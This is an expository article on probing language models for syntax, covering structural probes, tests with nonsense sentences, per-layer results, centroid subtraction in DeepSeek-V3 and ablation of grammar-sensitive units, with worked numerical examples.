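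$$d(i,j) \approx \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

To find $B$, they minimised the total error over sentences with known trees:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \Big|$$

Dividing by the squared length of each sentence $s$ keeps long sentences from dominating. The language model does not change during this training, and the same $B$ is used for every sentence.

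According to Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, squared distances worked considerably better in practice than plain ones. There is also a geometric reason to prefer them. Suppose that every link in the tree has its own direction, at right angles to all the others:

| Word | Position |
|---|---|
| ate | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| child | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| apples | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
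| red | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

"The" and "red" differ by one in all four coordinates, so their squared distance is 4, the number of links between them. The same construction works for any tree. Unsquared distances cannot match the link counts when a verb has three dependents. Each dependent is one link from the verb and two links from the other dependents, so the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between every pair, which is impossible for three different points.

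For a new sentence, the probe has only the hidden states. It computes a distance for every pair of words and then draws the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here are invented predictions for the five closest pairs in the example:

| Pair | Links in the correct tree | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| red, apples | 1 | 0.9 |
| The, child | 1 | 1.1 |
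| ate, red | 2 | 1.2 |
| child, ate | 1 | 1.3 |
| ate, apples | 1 | 1.4 |

The procedure starts with the closest pair and adds links in order, skipping any link that would close a loop. The first four pairs already connect all five words, so "ate" never gets its link to "apples". Three of the four links are correct, for a score of 75%. Researchers call this the undirected unlabelled attachment score, because it ignores which word of a pair depends on the other and what the relation is. (Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to estimate how deep each word is in the tree, which supplies the direction.)

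The tree in this example only joins neighbouring words, so a procedure that ignored the language model could have drawn it and also scored 75%. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, point out that the task is much easier when the links have no directions or labels. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, but just over a billion if every link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

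The trees recovered from BERT were more accurate than Hewitt and Manning had expected. A recent replication, *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), recovered 81.5% of the links from BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models. A tree drawn at random gets $2/n$ of the links right on average in a sentence of $n$ words, or about 10% for sentences of the length used in the replication. The same kind of probe got 9.3% from a control model trained on shuffled text, so training a probe on correct trees is not enough for it to succeed. The 81.5% is a share of the links in a treebank, so it does not measure how much of BERT's computation the trees explain.

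### Sixty-four dimensions, and a tree for any set of points

Vigneaux and colleagues followed Hewitt and Manning in using a matrix $B$ with 64 rows, so the probe reduces each of BERT-base's 768-coordinate hidden states to 64 numbers. The researchers chose the number of rows, so the ratio of 64 to 768, about 8%, doesn't measure how much of the model is syntax.

But researchers choose the number of dimensions, 64 in this case. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) used 256, and also trained a variant with as many dimensions as the hidden state. The larger variant recovered trees about as well as the ordinary probe, so the extra dimensions seem to add little. The same 64 dimensions would be a smaller share of GPT-J's hidden state, 1.6% of its 4,096 coordinates, but only because GPT-J is wider. The number of dimensions a tree needs also depends on the sentence. For example,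 an exact copy of a 20-word tree takes 19.

A more serious problem is that $B$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. If hidden states hardly vary along a direction that distinguishes subjects from objects, the probe can multiply that direction by a hundred. The 64 dimensions could therefore contain half of the variation in the hidden states or a thousandth of it, and the attachment score would be the same. The same directions may also carry information about word meaning or topic, which the probe is not trained to detect. Stanford NLP notes that a probe tests only whether a model encodes something in a form that the probe can extract.

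Getting a tree is not evidence either, because any set of points has a minimum spanning tree. *StructLens*, for example, builds trees without using grammar. It links each token after the first to exactly one earlier token, the most similar one, so the result is always a tree (one of 24 possible trees for five tokens), whatever the vectors are.

The shape of these trees can be informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of four linked tokens were more often consecutive in the middle layers than in early or late ones, and shuffling the input made them consecutive less often. During the training of OLMo 2 7B, consecutive groups of three became common earlier than consecutive groups of five. The researchers did not compare the groups with the phrases linguists identify.

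The only evidence from the structural probe is how well its trees match the linguists' trees on new sentences, so it matters which links match.

### Links within phrases and links between clauses

Vigneaux and colleagues took the overall score apart. They trained structural probes on five models, three that read the whole sentence at once (BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base and ModernBERT-base) and two that predict the next word (GPT-2 small and GPT-J). They then calculated a separate score for each of 42 grammatical relations. The probes never saw the names of the relations. The ranking in BERT-base looks like this:

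| Recovery | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Parts of a fixed expression | "as well as" |
| | Passive auxiliary and its verb | "**was told**" |
| | Placeholder subject and its verb | "**there is** a cat" |
| Fairly good | Adjective and noun | "**red apples**" |
| Low to middling | Coordinated words | "**Anna** and **Ruth**" |
| | Noun and the verb of its relative clause | "the **child** who **ate** it" |
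| Worst | Two clauses side by side | "I **know** Anna: she will **tell**" |
| | Main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause | "Ruth **left** because Anna **sighed**" |

The development data contain 293 links to adverbial clauses and 286 between passive auxiliaries and their verbs. These two relations are about equally common but are at opposite ends of the ranking, so rarity does not explain why some relations rank low.

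The overall score doesn't show this because it counts every link equally. By the researchers' counts, four common relations make up 42% of all links: a preposition and the word it modifies, a preposition and its object, a determiner and its noun, and two nouns in a compound. Links to adverbial clauses, side-by-side clauses, relative clauses and clauses that serve as objects make up only 3.5%, so a probe that missed all of these could still score 96%. Linguists use trees largely to represent clauses nested inside other clauses, so 81.5% is a rather poor guide to whether BERT represents the parts of a tree that matter most to the argument.

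Two properties of a relation predict most of the variation in its score. One is how far apart the two words usually are in the sentence. The other is how varied the heads are, the head being the word that the other one depends on. For BERT-base, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted this equation:

$$\text{score} \approx 1.045 - 0.252\,m - 0.082\,H + 0.163\,s$$

Here $m$ is the average logarithm of the distance in words, $s$ is the spread of that logarithm, and $H$ is the diversity of the heads. If all distances in a relation doubled, $m$ would rise by 0.69 and the predicted score would fall by about 17 percentage points. The positive sign on $s$ makes sense because, at a given average, a relation with a wide spread tends to include many short links that are easy to recover.

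The diversity measure is a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the word $x$ is the head and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words' vectors, from 0 to 1. Suppose that a relation has just two heads, equally common. If the words have nothing in common, $H$ is 1 bit. If they are as close as "is" and "was" might be, with a similarity of 0.8, $H$ is only 0.15 bits. Every extra bit lowers the predicted score by about 8 points. The diversity of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

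The equation accounts for 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base and 61% to 75% across the five models. The signs are the same in all five. Vigneaux and colleagues conclude that there are limits to how abstractly the models represent syntax. A fully general notion of "adverbial clause" would work equally well whichever verbs the sentence contained.

This interpretation is reasonable, but the result could also come from the probe. It uses one linear map for all 42 relations, and such a map has more trouble fitting a relation whose heads point in many different directions, however the model handles the relation. Relations with varied heads may also be more ambiguous. A passive auxiliary nearly always belongs to the next participle, but an adverbial clause can often attach to any of several verbs, and the choice depends on what the sentence is about.

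The hidden states contain information more useful than proximity, at least for clauses that serve as objects, as in "I think he needs cookies". These clauses can be as far from their heads as adverbial clauses are. In both relations, about a tenth of the links span 17 words or more. Yet the probe recovers object clauses moderately well, and its accuracy on them hardly falls with distance.

### Nonsense words and distracting nouns

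Probes might also get some of their links from meaning. If a sentence contains "child", "ate" and "apples", you can guess what ate what without parsing it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested this with sentences like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a treebank with invented English-looking words, keeping endings such as the plural -s. The grammar, and therefore the correct tree, stayed the same. They trained two probes on the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal sentences, then applied them to the nonsense sentences.

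One of the probes was a variant that learns to draw the correct spanning tree directly, and its scores fell by an average of 15.4 points. It still recovered 20.4 points more from BERT than from a baseline that knew only each word's identity and position. For the structural probe, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used a different measure, the correlation between predicted and true tree distances:

- BERT's lead over a simple baseline, which links the word positions that are most often linked in training sentences of the same length, shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, or by 53%.
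- RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017.
- GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 that comes from joining each word to its neighbour.

Even on normal sentences, BERT was less than 0.08 better on this measure than a method that doesn't use the words at all.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the models have learned, because the probes were not trained on nonsense and may have transferred badly to it. Some loss would be expected even if the probes had transferred well. In "Anna told Ruth about the burglary with a sigh", only the meanings of the words show that "with a sigh" belongs to "told". Once the nouns are nonsense, nobody can recover that link reliably, but the test still counts the original tree as the only correct one. A fall of 15 points therefore probably overstates how far the probe was using meaning as a substitute for grammar. Asking people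 to parse the same nonsense sentences could show by how much.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) probed Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found that a word's predictability had little effect on whether the probe linked it correctly. They suggest that probes should cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep ones. This is compatible with the earlier result, although the two seem to conflict. In "she let the cat out of the colander", the last word is very improbable, but the model has seen it in many other sentences, so it has much more information about that word than about an invented one.

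Diego-Simón and colleagues also generated 80,000 sentences to vary one thing at a time. Inserting adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", pushes the subject away from its verb without adding another possible subject. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on the link between subject and verb by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. In ordinary sentences, the trained probe did about as badly on links ten levels down as the raw hidden states did without it.

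Nouns other than the subject also caused errors. The researchers mainly report these tests for an extended structural probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", this probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat". A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link displaces a correct one, here the link between "by" and "cat". Even with a single distracting noun, wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, which can use the words on both sides of a given word.

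Early demonstrations were more encouraging. Stanford NLP showed the trees read from BERT-large for four sentences that had more and more nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close together in all four trees. Stanford NLP offered these as an illustration and left a full study for later. The pattern mostly did not hold with thousands of sentences and newer models.

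The probe did worse when the subject and the distracting noun agreed in number, as "mouse" and "cat" do, than when they differed. Earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found the opposite for language models, which are more confident about the verb when the two nouns agree. That makes sense, because a model that looks at the wrong singular noun will still choose "moves".

Diego-Simón and colleagues do not settle what causes the errors. The probe may learn to prefer short links because treebanks contain many links between adjacent words. The models may store trees in a form that no linear map can read without distortion, or they may get some trees wrong. Despite these errors, the probes recovered links far more accurately overall than the raw hidden states or a baseline that used only the distance between words.

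### The layers where syntax is easiest to read

The LessWrong commenter added that if language models build trees at all, they probably do it in layers 1 to 8. The commenter was drawing on a speculative post about medium-sized models, most likely *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*. That post measured how much the last token of a prompt attends to other tokens at each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. In the first eight layers, the last token spread its attention widely. The post suggests that such layers might be working out syntax, among other tasks that benefit from access to all the tokens at once. This is a guess based on attention patterns, and the post did not search for trees.

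Probes give more direct evidence. Vigneaux and colleagues trained a separate probe at many points in each model and found the best one:

| Model | Layers | Most readable at | Links recovered there |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | Layer 8 | 81.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 12 | Layer 9 | 78.8% |
| ModernBERT-base | 22 | Layer 15 | 76.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | Layer 8 | 77.6% |
| GPT-J | 28 | Layer 8 | 78.3% |

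Layer 8 comes up for three models, but it is two thirds of the way through BERT-base and GPT-2 small and less than a third of the way through GPT-J. Agarwal and colleagues found the best layer in the first half for most of their 32 models, a quarter of which are at least as large as GPT-J. Diego-Simón and colleagues used layer 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B because their earlier work had found trees easiest to read there. So the commenter was roughly right that syntax is not handled mainly in the last layers, but the range of 1 to 8 does not carry over from one model to another.

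A model may also build the tree before the layer where a probe reads it best. A tree that is easiest to read at layer 8 must have formed by then, perhaps gradually. Vigneaux and colleagues found that BERT's deeper layers are better at long links than its early ones, and they cite a 2025 study in which BERT appeared to assemble trees from the bottom up. If so, the model would join "red" to "apples" before connecting "apples" to a distant verb. The decline in probe accuracy in later layers is harder to interpret. The model may have finished with the tree and overwritten it with information about the next word, or it may still hold the tree in a form that a linear probe reads less well.

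GPT-J is about fifty times as large as BERT-base, yet the probe recovers three percentage points fewer of the links from it. This table therefore gives no evidence that trees become easier to find as models grow. The difference is only weak evidence about the effect of size, though, because BERT uses the whole sentence to represent each word, while GPT-J uses only the text up to that word.

### Readable trees and correct grammar

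If a model relied on the tree that a probe finds, we might expect models with more readable trees to be better at grammar. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and their results were mostly negative. The finding is somewhat more convincing because the team included Manning, who co-invented the structural probe, and Murty, who helped develop the tree projections of 2022.

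They trained three syntactic probes on every model. One was the structural probe and another was the wider variant of it. The last, the head-word probe, picks out the word that each word depends on. They then applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP and compared the scores with each model's accuracy on the benchmark. With $x$ as a model's probe score and $y$ as its BLiMP accuracy, they fitted a straight line:

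$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

A better model may have better hidden states for every purpose, which would raise both scores even if trees played no role. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a non-syntactic control probe on the layers they had chosen for the syntactic probes. It predicts the GloVe similarity of two words of the same class, such as two plural nouns. GloVe is an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

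| Probe | Share of variation in BLiMP accuracy explained (adjusted $R^2$) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.117 |
| Structural, full width | 0.035 | 0.157 |
| Head-word | −0.033 | 0.998 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.117 | 0.031 |

(Adjusted $R^2$ subtracts the fit expected by chance, so it can be negative.) None of the syntactic probes is a statistically significant predictor of BLiMP accuracy. The only significant predictor is a control probe, and its effect is tiny.

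Results for individual areas of grammar were not much better. For subject-verb agreement, models with higher structural probe scores did slightly worse, though the trend was far from significant. The exception was the choice between words like "himself" and "herself", where the structural probe explained 27% of the variation and the wider variant 36%. But the control probe explained 30% of the variation in irregular word forms, although its training had nothing to do with grammar. With 13 areas and several probes, an occasional match like this is not very surprising, and Agarwal and colleagues are suspicious of the exception.

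The figure of 0.049 means that differences in how well parse trees can be read from hidden states explain about 5% of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between these models. It does not measure how much of a language model's computation trees explain.

A whole tree may be too blunt a predictor, since most of its links have nothing to do with the point at issue. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the model has to choose "aggravate" over "aggravates", and the link that matters is the one between "prints" and the verb. Agarwal and colleagues called this the critical edge and checked, for four difficult sets of BLiMP pairs, whether the probe found it in the same sentences in which the model chose correctly. Two sets concerned agreement, and two concerned clauses like the one in "Anna knew who Ruth told", where "that" would be wrong. In three of the four, the two results matched in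 only 40% to 60% of sentences for most models. (A match includes cases where both failed.)

This match rate may be no better than chance, but it is difficult to interpret because it depends heavily on how hard each task is. Suppose a probe finds the critical edge in 90% of sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50%. Even if the model never succeeded without the edge, the two results would match in only 60% of sentences. It would be more informative to compare how often the model is right when the probe finds the edge with how often it is right when the probe does not.

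In a more direct test, Agarwal and colleagues compared the attachment scores of sentences each model had judged correctly with those of sentences it had judged wrongly. If readable trees went with good judgements, the correctly judged sentences should score higher. The difference was significant for at least five of the 32 models in only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets. This is the strongest part of the case against using probe scores to measure grammatical ability, because each comparison is within a single model and so cannot be obscured by differences in size or design between models.

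The lack of correlation between probe scores and BLiMP accuracy across models is weak evidence against trees, because it does not prove that any one model ignores its tree. All 32 models could use a tree for every agreement decision but store it in different ways, some of which suit a linear probe better than others. Probe scores would then depend on the storage format and BLiMP accuracy on how well each model used its tree, and the two might be unrelated. The models also generally do well on BLiMP, which leaves less variation to explain. They are not 32 independent cases either, since the sample includes four sizes each of GPT-2, Pythia and T5.

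The control probe's success with irregular forms shows that even a strong correlation would not have settled whether the models use what a probe finds. Settling that would require an intervention, which Agarwal and colleagues did not attempt. They cite a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy that changed hidden states to erase what a probe had found. The models' behaviour sometimes changed in the predicted way, but not consistently across models or probes.

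## Removing sentence structure from DeepSeek-V3's representations

A structural probe uses trees drawn by linguists to learn which directions to read. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) looked for syntax without trees, by averaging the vectors of sentences with the same sequence of word classes. They then removed what they had found and measured what changed. They mainly studied DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, more than eighty times as many as the largest model in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison. They examined only the hidden states and did not have the model generate text from altered ones, so we can't tell from the experiment whether DeepSeek-V3 uses what they removed.

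### Syntactic and semantic centroids

"We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" have unrelated meanings, but both consist of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, a determiner and a plural noun. Averaging the representations of many such sentences should mostly cancel out their different meanings and leave what they have in common. Acevedo and colleagues call this average the syntactic centroid.

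The semantic centroid is the average of the representations of a sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. The translations share the sentence's meaning but use different words and often a different structure. The English original is not included.

Gemini and ChatGPT wrote most of the material. After filtering, 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words remained, covering 96 word-class sequences with at least five sentences each. Every sentence had a "syntax twin" with the same word-class sequence but an unrelated meaning and very few shared words. The centroids for the original sentences came from the twins, and vice versa. Otherwise, subtracting a centroid from a sentence's representation would also have subtracted parts of the representations it was later compared with.

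The researchers made a single vector for each sentence by either joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end (concatenation), which preserves their order, or averaging them, which loses it. They used the last six tokens for syntax and the last three for meaning.

### Subtracting a projection

If $X$ is the vector of a sentence and $S$ is its syntactic centroid, the sentence without its syntactic component is

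$$X \perp S = X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\, S$$

Suppose two twins have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), so their centroid $S$ is (2, 2), and the sentence's vector $X$ is (7, 1). Then $X \cdot S = 16$ and $|S|^2 = 8$, so the projection is twice the centroid, (4, 4). Subtracting it from $X$ leaves (3, −3), which is at right angles to the centroid.

Subtracting the centroid itself would leave (5, −1), which still points partly in the centroid's direction. Subtracting a centroid can also create similarity. If the representations of two sentences have almost no component in the centroid's direction, subtracting it from both gives them a new component in common. Acevedo and colleagues saw this happen when they subtracted the representation of a Spanish translation from those of a sentence and its English paraphrase.

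In a real model, each sentence loses only one direction out of thousands.

### Comparing neighbours

To measure how similar the originals are to their twins, Acevedo and colleagues compared neighbourhoods. They took an original sentence, found its nearest neighbour among the other originals, and looked up the twins of both. They then ranked all the twins by their distance from the first sentence's twin and noted the rank of the neighbour's twin. If the model arranges the two sets of sentences in the same way, this rank will be low. They repeated the procedure in the other direction, from twins to originals. With $N$ sentences and average ranks $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_2$ in the two directions,

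$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\bar r_1 + \bar r_2}{N}$$

With 2,000 sentences, if the two arrangements are unrelated, the average rank is about 1,000 and the similarity is about 0. If the average rank is 300 in both directions, the similarity is 0.7. If every sentence has the same nearest neighbour in both sets, the similarity is almost exactly 1.

With concatenated tokens, the similarity between originals and twins was above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. With averaged tokens it was lower, but still above 0.4 at every layer. The drop makes sense because averaging discards word order. Randomly paired sentences scored about 0.

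Subtracting the syntactic centroids lowered the similarity with both kinds of vector. Acevedo and colleagues plot the drop and call it "a significant fraction" of the similarity, but they don't give a number. They also say the subtraction was only partially effective, so a good deal of similarity remained.

Any subtraction might lower similarity, so Acevedo and colleagues also tried subtracting mismatched centroids, which belonged to a randomly chosen different word-class sequence. These lowered similarity less than the correct centroids did at every layer when tokens were averaged, but only in the first and last layers when tokens were concatenated. In the middle layers, the mismatched centroids caused an unusually large drop in similarity, which they leave for future work to explain.

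The centroids may have a lot in common. Liu and Neubig found that hidden states often point in roughly the same direction, so subtracting any centroid could remove much of what all sentences share. A shift common to all vectors can affect Acevedo and colleagues' measure, although they argue that it can't. They scale every vector to length one before measuring distances, which gives the same ranks as cosine similarity, and a common shift affects those ranks. Until someone repeats the test with the common part removed first, the middle-layer results are weak evidence that the centroids are specific to one structure.

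### Where syntax and meaning are strongest

The similarity between sentences with the same structure hardly varied across layers. The similarity between English paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and clearly dropped only at the last layer. This is plausible because paraphrases use different words in a different order, so the model has to combine the words before it can represent their shared meaning. Averaging the tokens made paraphrases more similar, whereas it had made sentences with the same structure less similar.

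Subtracting the semantic centroids strongly reduced the similarity of paraphrases, mostly in the central layers. Subtracting mismatched centroids reduced it less. Centroids made from four languages worked about as well as those made from six, so more translations would probably not have helped.

The results for syntax were very similar in the two smaller models that Acevedo and colleagues tested, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. Representations of paraphrases were again most similar in the inner layers, but in Gemma the similarity peaked at a much earlier layer and then dipped. In Pythia-6.9b, which has saved copies available from training, the share of the vectors that lay along the syntactic centroids peaked much earlier in training than the share along the semantic centroids.

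### An asymmetry, and a result that conflicts with it

Acevedo and colleagues then removed each centroid and measured the effect on the other kind of similarity. Removing the semantic centroid barely changed the similarity of syntax twins, and removing a mismatched semantic centroid had at least as large an effect. Removing the syntactic centroid mattered more. It noticeably reduced the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the central layers, though the similarity stayed well above chance. Removing mismatched syntactic centroids reduced it less. Both smaller models showed the same pattern.

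They suggest that removing syntax may also remove information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. The word-class labels could also be responsible, because they distinguish past from present tense and singular from plural nouns. A "syntactic" centroid therefore contains some meaning by definition, and a paraphrase will usually have the same tense as the original.

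Part of the asymmetry could also come from how the researchers built the vectors. They tested syntax on concatenated tokens and meaning on averaged ones, because each signal is stronger in that form. But a semantic centroid captures less of a concatenated vector than of an averaged one, because the last three tokens of an Arabic sentence and a German one rarely correspond, and joining them in order blurs the shared meaning. Removing a weak semantic component should have little effect on syntax. Running both tests on both kinds of vector would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

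A second pair of tests did not use neighbour ranks. In one, a linear classifier had to identify which of the 96 word-class sequences a sentence had. In the other, the researchers checked how often a sentence's own paraphrase was among the three most similar of all the paraphrases. The figures are percentages at each model's best layer:

| Removed | DeepSeek-V3: sequence | DeepSeek-V3: paraphrase | Qwen2-7b: sequence | Qwen2-7b: paraphrase | Gemma3-12b: sequence | Gemma3-12b: paraphrase |
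|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | 85 | 82 | 91 | 86 | 55 |
| Syntactic centroid | 10 | 90 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 64 |
| Semantic centroid | 85 | 66 | 82 | 66 | 86 | 42 |
| Mismatched syntactic centroid | 81 | 85 | 79 | 90 | 78 | 54 |
| Mismatched semantic centroid | 85 | 83 | 82 | 88 | 85 | 53 |

Removing the syntactic centroid made paraphrases easier to find in all three models, by one to nine percentage points, although it had made them less similar to their originals by neighbour rank. These are single runs, so the one-point rise in Qwen means little. But we would expect a rise if common structure makes unrelated sentences look alike and so makes it harder to match sentences by meaning. The two results may be compatible, because part of the neighbourhood similarity between originals and paraphrases could come from properties such as tense. Removing those would lower the similarity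 without making any particular paraphrase harder to find.

DeepSeek-V3's altered vectors may still contain information about structure, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 10%. The researchers trained the classifier on unaltered twins, so it probably relied on much the same directions that the subtraction removes. A new classifier trained on altered vectors might do much better. It could even use the effects of the subtraction, because an altered sentence's vector is exactly perpendicular to its own centroid and usually not to the other 95.

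A different method also separated syntax from meaning in Pythia 410M, a much smaller model. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) trained a transformation to divide the model's representations into a syntactic and a semantic part. In the syntactic test, each sentence had one counterpart built on the same grammatical template and 70 that matched it in meaning. The semantic test reversed the numbers. The syntactic part was better at finding the sentence with the same template, and the semantic part was better at finding the one with the same meaning, so the separation does not depend on centroids or neighbour ranks.

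### A sequence of word classes is not a tree

The sentence "I ate the mango with a spoon" has the same sequence of word classes as "I liked the twist in the plot", but their trees differ. "With a spoon" belongs to "ate the mango", while "in the plot" belongs to "the twist". Acevedo and colleagues raise this problem, but they checked examples of every sequence by hand and found that sentences with the same sequence tended to share one structure.

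The check makes it unlikely that many centroids mix different trees. But if every sequence has only one tree, the experiment can't distinguish a model that represents trees from one that only records the class of each word in order, because both would place syntax twins in similar neighbourhoods. One could distinguish them by collecting many sentences of the "spoon" type and many of the "plot" type, and testing whether their centroids differ by more than the change of topic would explain.

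The results across layers favour the simpler explanation. Similarity was already above 0.7 in the earliest layers, where the model has had few steps in which to combine words into phrases. The class of most words can be identified, or at least narrowed down, without context. Structural probes, by contrast, usually recover trees best deeper in a network.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, compared word order with tree position more directly, in seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a small transformer to reconstruct each sentence from the vector at the full stop after it. They then replaced this vector with an approximation built from the sentence's words, each paired with a position. One version used the word's place counted from both ends of the sentence, and the other used the path from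 the word to the root of the dependency tree.

The version based on word order worked much better. The small transformer often reconstructed sentences more accurately from it than from the models' real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly captures linear order. However, the task favours that conclusion, because the transformer had to output the words in order, and the full stop is only one token. In another experiment, they edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network behaved as it would for "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A network can therefore use grammatical position, even if that isn't the main information stored at the end of a sentence.

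### A rank is not a percentage

With 2,000 sentences, a fall in similarity from 0.7 to 0.35 after a subtraction would mean that the average rank had gone from 300 to 650. It would not show that the centroid accounted for half of the syntax, because ranks depend on which sentences are in the sample, and a small change in the vectors can reorder many neighbours that are almost equally far away.

An earlier study from the same group, *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (2025), tested a closely related rank measure by comparing random 100-component vectors with shorter versions that kept only some of the components. A rough calculation for 2,000 such vectors gives a similarity of about 0.9 when the shorter versions keep half of the components, so a similarity of 0.7 doesn't mean 70% overlap.

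Acevedo and colleagues also report the share of a sentence vector's squared length that lies along a centroid. In the two-dimensional example, the sentence (7, 1) has a squared length of 50 and its projection (4, 4) has a squared length of 32, so the share is 64%. In DeepSeek-V3, the two centroids' combined share peaked at about 40% in the central layers. Meaning accounted for more of that than syntax did, so syntax's share was less than 20%. In the initial layers, syntax accounted for more than meaning, but the total was smaller.

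This share depends on how the researchers set up the calculation. They first subtracted the average of all the sentences' representations, which removes any syntax that short English statements have in common. Acevedo and colleagues also think that what remains outside the centroids probably includes syntax and meaning that a simple average fails to capture.

*Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculated a similar share for single words in six pretrained transformers. It split the average vector of a word such as "walk", used as a verb, into a part common to all uses of "walk", a part common to all verbs, and a part specific to "walk" as a verb. This last part was consistently present and grew across layers. It also contained information about word class that the part common to all verbs lacked, so an average over a class can miss some of what a model encodes about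 that class. The same could be true of syntactic centroids. These shares are very weak evidence about trees, because the vectors were averaged over contexts before being split, and a word's place in a tree depends mostly on context.

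## Counting and disabling the units that respond to grammar

Acevedo and colleagues removed syntactic centroids from DeepSeek-V3's vectors but did not test how this affected its output. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) disabled units that respond to grammar and measured how the models' judgements changed for all 67 grammatical patterns in BLiMP. They used seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B.

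### Finding the units for each pattern

The method comes from brain imaging, where neuroscientists find the regions that process faces by comparing the brain's responses to faces and to other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues similarly compared each model's responses to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of one BLiMP pattern. Their units were the coordinates of the hidden state after every layer, so GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per layer, has 76,800 units.

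They recorded the absolute value of each unit at the last token of every sentence. For each unit, they then calculated a t-statistic, the difference between its averages for the two kinds of sentence divided by the standard error of that difference. They selected the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics as the set for that pattern, which is 768 units in GPT-2 XL.

A high t-statistic means a difference is reliable, not that it is large. Suppose a unit averages 2.0 on 1,000 grammatical sentences and 1.9 on 1,000 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. Its t-statistic is about 4.5, even though the two sets of values overlap almost completely.

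The sets were consistent across different sentences. When the researchers split each pattern's sentences in half and chose units separately on each half, the two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the pattern. Two random sets of this size would share about 1%. The sets chosen by dividing grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups also shared about 1%, which suggests that the method does not simply pick the same unusual units every time.

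### What happens when the units are off

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then chose units using half of the sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, compared with 1.68 points when they set a random 1% of units to zero.

Gemma and Mistral account for most of the average drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by about 4 to 6 points in four of the others and by 0.76 in DeepSeek LLM 7B, a much smaller model than DeepSeek-V3. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average drop would be 3.9 points. Most of the models kept most of their grammatical ability, since guessing gives 50% on BLiMP and a model that starts at 80% would have to lose 30 points to fall to that level.

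The contrast with random units also depends on how many units are off and what replaces their values:

| Units disabled | Fall in accuracy, chosen units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Disabling a random 5% of the units did nearly as much damage as disabling the selected 5%. This may be because a few coordinates in a transformer's hidden state often have very large values, and a larger random sample is more likely to include some of them. The average in the last row was a single number for the whole model rather than each unit's own typical value, so using it to disable units is somewhat disruptive. Even so, the small gap in that row makes the causal evidence weaker than the headline comparison of 7.61 with 1.68 suggests.

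The way the researchers chose the units may also have weakened the effect. A next-word model uses its hidden state at the last token to predict what comes after the sentence. By then it has already assigned a probability to every word in the sentence, and those probabilities determine its BLiMP score. The method therefore finds units that differ after the sentence has been scored. Disabling them can lower accuracy only by changing what they do at earlier tokens, where they may have a different role. This could help explain why accuracy did not fall most on the patterns with the most consistent units.

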